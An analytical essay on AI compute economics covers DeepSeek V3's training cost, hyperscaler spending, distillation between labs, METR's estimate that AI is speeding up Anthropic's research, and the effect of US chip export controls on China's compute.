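The figure is believable. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). Each chip would have needed to run at about a third of its top speed, which is normal for a large run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours using general scaling formulas.

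But the $5.6 million covers only part of the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek states that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on model designs, methods and data. It also leaves out wages and is calculated as if the chips were rented. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks. Buying them at the H100's price of roughly $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours to train. At the same rental price, those hours would have cost about $62 million, 11 times as much as V3. Mixture of experts can explain most of the gap, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, also 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Llama was therefore an expensive model to compare with. By Amodei's figures, V3's saving looks smaller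 next to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Spending after January 2025

The biggest buyers of chips have raised their capital spending about threefold since 2024, whereas they would have cut it or stopped raising it if the investors who sold Nvidia's shares had been right. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $250 billion in 2024 and over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025. In January they planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026, and by October they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also puts this at nearly three times the level of two years before. With SpaceX, which now includes xAI, the total could reach $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the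 stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Spending showed no sign of a pause in between. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) recorded that in autumn 2025 Google raised its spending plans for that year and expected demand to keep straining supply through 2026.

Capital spending is a rough measure of training, though. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, and much of what the four companies build serves customers who never train a model. The figures show that cheaper training did not shrink demand for chips, but they can't show that training runs grew.

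They also don't show that efficiency caused the increase. If effective compute had become six times cheaper each year and nothing else had changed, a threefold rise in spending over two years would imply an elasticity of about 1.3. Other things did change, so the true elasticity could be lower, perhaps below one.

### Prices, revenue and rivalry

Part of the increase in spending only covered higher prices. When Amazon raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion, it blamed the rising cost of memory, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. But prices explain only a small part of the increase. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

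Revenue matters more. In early 2026 Google's cloud business was growing 63% a year and Amazon's 28%. The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* attributes this growth to demand from thousands of outside customers, and S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply. Todd estimates that AI developers' own sales have grown even faster, about 8-fold a year in 2026. Epoch AI thinks rapid growth in revenue and funding let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world total grew.

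Revenue and rebound overlap as explanations for higher spending. Some customers buy more because AI has become cheaper, and others because the same training budget now produces a model worth paying for. In both cases, efficiency raises spending. Revenue from customers who would have bought the service anyway, and have only just got round to it, has a separate cause, but company accounts don't distinguish it from the rest.

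Meta is a clearer example of how a firm reasons about efficiency, because it treats savings it only expects as a reason to build now. It told investors that its Muse AI was very expensive to run, but that it expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make Muse profitable once its sales had grown. Meanwhile, it raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range to $135 billion.

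Rivalry is the hardest cause to measure. In the third quarter, four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total (all but Microsoft) spent more on investment than their operations brought in, and some are borrowing to cover the difference. They might do this because they fear falling behind, or because they expect the investment to pay off. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient but that the opportunity would not wait. Fitzgerald also counts mentions of superintelligence in the companies' reports to investors, and found none for Amazon or Google that quarter. Both companies justified the spending to shareholders by pointing to customers, though companies may tell governments something different.

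The record therefore rules out the prediction that cheaper training would quickly reduce spending. It fits Amodei's account, but it would also fit if efficiency had only a modest effect and customers and competitors mainly drove spending.

### Final runs, experiments and users

Developers use compute mainly for final runs that produce released models, the research that comes before them, and serving users. The best evidence on how much goes to final runs is Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated what the companies' released models cost to train, assuming rents of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column is the product of the two before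 it.

| Developer | Period | Research compute, including final runs | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

All three companies spent most of the money on experiments, synthetic data, and models they never released. If V3's final run made up a similar share of DeepSeek's research compute for the model, the total would have been roughly $25 million to $58 million, still excluding wages. This estimate is rough because the shares cover everything a company released in a year rather than a single model.

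Followers may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leader what works, but three companies are too few to settle this, as Denain and Wu acknowledge. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, while Zhipu's does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them.

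These are also shares of spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of operations, because chips sit idle more often during research while people fix bugs or wait for the next test.

Serving users is the other large use of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, whereas research had the larger share in 2024. OpenAI's total capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, so its compute for serving must have grown even faster.

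Anthropic published a different breakdown in September 2026, days after Amodei called for pacing. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute used by AI-led projects, while a Korean summary, 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), describes it as safety's share within those projects.

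Neither figure separates final runs from experiments. A single week can also be unrepresentative, since the split may change a lot when a large run starts or ends. Anthropic has an interest in looking open while it campaigns for pacing. 박정환 notes that to check the numbers, outsiders would need Anthropic's definitions and would have to re-sort a random sample of the work. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators this kind of access. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company chose to track compute partly because it considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify.

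### American and Chinese budgets

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about as much on compute and infrastructure alone as it had on everything in 2025. By You's calculations, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

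Commitments for later years are much larger. In September, The Information ran the headline *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. By November, Anthropic's share-sale filing listed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic would need more than 20 years to spend that much, so the commitments make sense only if it expects to keep growing quickly. According to Fitzgerald, Google has $924 billion in purchase commitments.

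Lenders and investors have been willing to fund this growth so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that money is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. Chips and buildings could run short sooner. Microsoft cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending is also growing faster than the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. They can keep that up only by taking a larger share of the world's chips or getting more computing for each dollar.

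The Chinese figures are older and much smaller. Zhipu raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million in their Hong Kong listings, according to China Innovation Watch. Together, these sums would have paid for about 11 days of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. Other Chinese developers are far richer. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion over three years, about as much as OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 alone.

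DeepSeek publishes no comparable accounts. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but bans on advanced chips were. If so, Chinese developers can't respond to an American rebound by ordering more chips. They can still use a saving to train a better model or run more experiments, but only on the chips they already have.

### Where the extra compute went

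Until 2024, developers put much of the savings from efficiency gains into larger training runs. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier models had grown about 4- to 5-fold a year, far faster than hardware improved, so developers were clearly not using better methods to train the same models for less.

This has since changed, at least at Anthropic, where most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months takes about 33,000 H100s, less than 3% of that total, so even several such runs at once would leave most of the chips free. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, 17 times as many as two years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that one million H100s could handle dozens of runs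 on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time.

Some of the growth in training spending went to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek spent about $10,000 on everything after V3's pretraining and context extension. For MiniMax-M1, a later Chinese reasoning model, the reinforcement learning stage alone took three weeks on 512 chips and cost about $530,000, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). That is over 50 times as much, but still far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Amodei expected the leading developers to be spending soon.

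Experiments probably took more of the savings. Tadepalli explains that demand for experiments should rise as AI gets better at research, because researchers with more ideas need more compute to test them. A lab whose staff become more productive therefore has good reason to buy more chips. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra research compute that Anthropic would have bought in response to its staff becoming more productive. Tadepalli infers this from a simple model, and Anthropic has not published the spending figures that would confirm it.

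Ever-larger training runs were therefore more typical of the years before 2025 than of those since. As a result, the biggest spender's advantage depends less on affording one enormous run than on testing many ideas and serving many users at once. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is a fair guide to the compute cost for a developer that already knows what works. Based on the shares above, a developer that has to find out for itself would need roughly four to ten times as much.

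## Whether a gain stays with the side that made it

A developer that already knows what works can skip most of the experiments that the first developer had to run. The effect of an efficiency gain on the race therefore depends on how soon the other side learns the method behind it. If both sides get the method at once, their compute ratio stays the same, but if the follower learns it late or never, the leader moves further ahead. Leaks from the leading labs help the follower. AI systems that help with AI research may help the leader more, because the company with the most chips can run the most copies of these systems.

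### What a delay is worth

The basic formula for the time lead, ln *R* / ln *g*, assumes that both sides get every new method on the same day. Suppose instead that the follower gets each one *d* years late, and that new methods multiply efficiency by *a* each year. The follower is then always working with methods that are *a^d* times less efficient than the leader's. Its disadvantage in effective compute rises from *R* to *R* · *a^d*, and

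time lead = (ln *R* + *d* · ln *a*) / ln *g*

If a leader has ten times the follower's compute (*R* = 10), methods improve sixfold a year (*a* = 6), and training compute grows fourfold a year, then effective compute grows 24-fold a year (*g* = 24). The leader is about 9 months ahead if both sides get new methods at the same time. If the follower gets them six months later, the leader's advantage in effective compute rises from tenfold to 24-fold, and its time lead grows to about 12 months. The delay adds only a little over three months because the follower's training compute keeps growing while it waits.

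The sixfold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. The lead gained from a delay varies less than that. Six months of secrecy add just under three months to the time lead if methods improve only threefold a year, and about four and a half months if they improve 60-fold.

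Unlike an ordinary leak, the theft of all of a lab's methods would cut the delay to zero that day, but the delay would build up again unless the thefts continued. A thief who stole a finished model would avoid paying to train it but would still have to pay for the chips to run it.

### Can a follower invent its way ahead?

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute to stay competitive. It can copy the rival's methods, train on the outputs of the rival's models, or invent better methods, and only the last gives it a chance to overtake.

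Scarcity encourages invention. A lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails, so it has less reason to stick with what works than a lab whose runs are many times larger. DeepSeek developed a simpler way of doing reinforcement learning and a form of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each piece of text to the others, that needs less computation. In Osmonbekov (2026), *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, the analyst Brendan Burke credits Chinese labs with algorithms that cut the complexity of attention calculations by a factor of ten. The reduction for the whole model is smaller because attention is only part of its computation, but attention's share grows as texts get longer.

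Epoch AI still expects the richer labs to find more efficiency gains, because they can afford more experiments, get more out of methods that depend on scale, and pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

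When a follower publishes its methods, they don't help it catch up for long, because the leader can use them too. DeepSeek published its methods, and American labs can use them on far more chips than DeepSeek has.

Some know-how does seem to stay with the company that has it. In their "secret sauce" study, Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek turns compute into test scores 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Differences between companies accounted for 14–34% of the variation in performance, depending on which models the study included, while progress shared across the field accounted for only 3–10%.

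These numbers are an imperfect measure of secrecy, though. The study counts everything that sets a company apart, including help from a stronger "teacher" model, so part of a company's advantage may have come from someone else's model. The largest advantages were also among developers of small models, so they provide little evidence about how long a frontier lab can keep a method to itself.

### Copying the leader's methods

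Methods can spread when researchers gossip or change employers, and outsiders can often reconstruct them from public information. Knowing that something can be done also helps other labs. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one lab makes a breakthrough, others put far more effort into reproducing it.

A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about it. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many.

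With the same growth rates as before, a delay of four to seven months would give the leader a lead of 11 to 13 months instead of 9. But in both cases the followers knew what they were trying to reproduce. A lab that never mentions a method, and never releases a product that reveals it, may keep it to itself for much longer.

Ideas also leak from poorer labs to richer ones, because researchers move in that direction too and the big labs read the academic literature. This is another reason Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

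### Learning from the leader's models

Distillation is more one-sided, because a weak model has little to teach a strong one. DeepSeek's own experiments show how much a smaller model can pick up. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs and tested them on AIME (a mathematics competition for American high-school students), MATH, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI compares the results:

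| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion model uses well under half as many parameters per token as R1 and keeps most of R1's ability on all three tests. The smallest model still does well on MATH but scores nearly two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME, a harder test. Reporting only the MATH score would therefore make a follower look much closer to its teacher than it was.

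The savings in compute vary just as much. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, and several orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score. Epoch AI distrusts such large differences between tests and looks for broader comparisons, but there are few. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Other improvements may have contributed, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learn from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

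Distillation doesn't take much data either. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

Distillation has limits, however. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models, for example, do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. A follower probably still needs to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many settings. The leader can also keep its strongest models to itself or offer them only to selected customers.

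Epoch AI estimates, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several times but does not close it. If "several" means five, the leader's advantage in the example with a six-month delay falls from 24-fold to about 5-fold, and its time lead falls from 12 months to 6. A developer that wants only one narrow ability can save much more compute, which matters if a government mainly wants, say, a tool for finding software flaws.

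Released models fit this guess fairly well. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a threefold disadvantage in effective compute, much less than tenfold. The difference could come from distillation, tuning for benchmarks, or a compute gap between individual models that is smaller than the gap between company budgets.

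### The accusations against Chinese firms

By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. Osmonbekov reports that in September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had been training on the outputs of American models since 2024 and had extracted "capabilities worth billions". China's foreign ministry called the allegation groundless and credited the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance. Moonshot had already rejected the White House official's claim about Kimi K3.

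Neither accuser is neutral, since Anthropic competes with the firms it named and the agencies work for one of the two rival governments. But the practice is technically plausible because it requires so little data.

The agencies also claimed that distillation let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. That is an exaggeration, because DeepSeek had said that the figure covers only the final run. If DeepSeek used outputs from American models, that run would still have taken the same number of chip-hours, but an American company would have paid for part of what the figure leaves out.

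Chinese labs probably benefit from both distillation and genuine efficiency gains. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models keep an advantage on the most complex tasks. This is roughly what one would expect from followers that have learned much of what the leaders know and spend less to run their models.

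### AI that does AI research

In April, Epoch AI wrote that frontier companies can run more of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the compute gap stayed fixed. It called this a "wildcard" and thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing.

METR examined that effect inside Anthropic later in the year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

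Their main public measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also relies on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but the unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain.

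METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

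Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks. The company said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions weaken the public case for METR's conclusions, but they also show that Anthropic believes it has methods its rivals lack and sees value in keeping them secret.

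METR took no payment. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic had been more cautious in its public report in August, which said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that it had passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The difference matters because a doubling caused by AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed their early warning threshold in July.

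### How much faster would researchers have to be?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Researchers improve methods, which are only one of the two factors in effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. Doubling that pace means fitting two years' growth into one, or 576-fold growth. With training compute still growing fourfold, methods would have to improve 144-fold a year, which is 2.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra puts the required speedup at about 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

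Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so speeding up progress in methods takes a larger speedup in labour. If labour and experiments matter equally and research compute stays on its old path, methods that improve 2 to 3 times as fast require labour to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra estimates about 10 times, because new ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

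Other evidence points to a smaller effect, at least on whole research projects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, concludes from the same figure that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old.

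There is one small experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the change of model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment doesn't measure the total speed-up from AI, because nobody worked without it. A script's running time is also unusually easy to check, so the speed-up may differ on other research tasks.

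Models do worse at work that requires a researcher's judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on a wider range of work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A lab could still speed up a great deal if its people chose the questions and AI did the rest, but its pace would then depend on how fast those people could choose.

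### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes how much of the speedup METR should credit to AI. The argument depends on Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, so that extra chips become more useful. If the price of compute and the value of progress don't change, the most profitable response is to increase research compute by a factor of *K* as well. Progress then speeds up by

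*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

To double its progress this way, a lab needs to double both its researchers' productivity and its research compute. If it kept research compute the same, its researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive. On a logarithmic scale, AI contributes 55% of the joint gain and compute 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with the other 20% still due to something else.

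METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because a company can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow any faster. Some of Anthropic's staff also seem to agree with Tadepalli. In a passage that Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) takes from the post, a researcher says that code no longer holds them back, but that ideas and compute do. (An AI model wrote Barlark's summary.)

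The weakest assumption is that Anthropic could buy as much compute as it liked at a constant price. To get more compute, it has to find more chips or take them from training and paying customers. If each doubling of research compute made the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would buy much less, and AI's share of the joint gain would rise back to 80%. Tadepalli doubts that costs climb so steeply. But Anthropic has blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its losses, so a constant price is hard to believe too.

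The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI causing something. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have lost most of that gain as well, and METR's 80% could be right. If it ran more because its revenue was rising fast, AI caused less of the gain. Anthropic's single week of data can't settle this, but figures for research compute over several quarters would help.

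The exact split matters less for the contest between states than for predicting how fast AI will improve. A company with many chips has an advantage under both METR's explanation and Tadepalli's, and the advantage is more direct under Tadepalli's.

### A lab that saw no speed-up

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. The News International reported that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

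Google has both strong models and plenty of chips, so the October finding is a serious problem for the view that these lead automatically to faster progress. Anthropic may use AI better, or part of its acceleration may have nothing to do with AI. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together would fit either explanation. The two companies also use different measures of progress, and neither has published enough for outsiders to compare them.

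### Which force looks stronger

The table combines the two forces for a leader with ten times the follower's compute. Effective compute grows 24-fold a year at the old pace and 576-fold at the doubled pace. The follower speeds up too, because the leader's methods still reach it.

| When the follower gets new methods | Advantage in effective compute, old pace | Time lead, old pace | Advantage in effective compute, doubled pace | Time lead, doubled pace |
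|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 10-fold | 9 months | 10-fold | 4 months |
| Six months late | 24-fold | 12 months | 120-fold | 9 months |
| Six months late, with a fivefold saving from distillation | 5-fold | 6 months | 24-fold | 6 months |

In the last row, the time lead stays at six months, but the advantage it gives the leader grows from 5-fold to 24-fold. A follower could therefore stay six months behind and still face a much stronger opponent. If nothing leaked and only the leader doubled its pace, its time lead would grow by a year every year.

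That has not happened with released models. Nine months after Anthropic's acceleration began, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and the open-weight lag of about four months is shorter than one would expect from a tenfold compute gap alone. Up to the middle of 2026, copying and distillation look like the stronger force. This is fairly good evidence about released models but much weaker evidence about the contest as a whole, because some of the clearest signs of acceleration come from models that Anthropic has not released and Chinese labs can't distil.

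The balance probably shifts towards the leader as AI takes over more of the research. Under Greenblatt's formula, a side with ten times the research compute and the same number of human researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast. If AI did all the work and the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to chips, that side would also have ten times the labour, and its progress would be ten times as fast. A follower with a perfect copy of the leader's model would still have only a tenth as many AI researchers. It could keep up only by learning the results of the leader's research, which the leader would have more reason to hide.

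How soon this could matter is very uncertain. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, while models still can't design an evaluation that METR's staff would use. The leader's advantage would be more convincing if several labs saw an acceleration like Anthropic's, and if the gap in months between their best internal models and China's best were growing. Only the labs can currently see those internal models.

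## What export controls have done to the gap between the United States and China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the chips that Chinese developers can buy, while training methods have kept improving in both countries. This is the closest thing to an experiment on how much compute matters when efficiency is rising, but it is a messy one. A lot of restricted compute reached Chinese developers anyway, and they would probably have had fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls, because Chinese firms spend far less.

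### From the first chip ban to the rule on rented compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the export controls and has both tightened and eased them over time.

- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and similar chips, based on how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast as the A100 and H100 but have slower links, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recounts.
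- October 2023: BIS restricted those chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200 but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it suits running models better than training them. Nvidia sold it in China until April 2025.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
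- November 2025: BIS suspended a six-week-old rule that had extended some of its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
- Late 2025: Washington approved sales of the H200 to China. Beijing reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases and use Chinese chips instead, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).
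- August 2026: After the release of Kimi K3, BIS was mapping how Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, as Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026).
- November 2026: BIS restricted that kind of rental.

The last rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million points on BIS's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of about that speed. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the customer is American. According to BIS (2026),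 the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop firms using rented computers to get round the existing restrictions.

### How much compute China has

In April 2026 ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that Chinese firms could use. It converted each chip's arithmetic speed into a number of H100s:

| How Chinese firms got the compute | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
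| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, inferred from what it takes to train and run China's models, was also about 2.8 million. The world total was about 20 million. If American firms can use nearly all the rest, their advantage is about 6 to 1, or between 3 to 1 and 10 to 1 across the estimated range for China.

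Smuggled and rented chips provide just over half of China's compute, so China has roughly twice as much as it would have had if the controls had blocked both. In that case, the American advantage would have been about 14 to 1.

The smuggling figure could be far too low. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip and its share of the server draws about 1.4 kilowatts, that is roughly a million H100s, which would reduce the American advantage to about 5 to 1.

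Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on chip shipments, but some of the evidence is public. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Ordinary servers account for some of the difference. But the shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which suggests they were AI servers.

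Rented compute was also growing fast. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report from October, cites a forecast that rented compute would rise from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2.8 million is as much as ChinaTalk's figure for all of China's compute in April. The forecast predates the November rule.

### Ratios from 2 to 25

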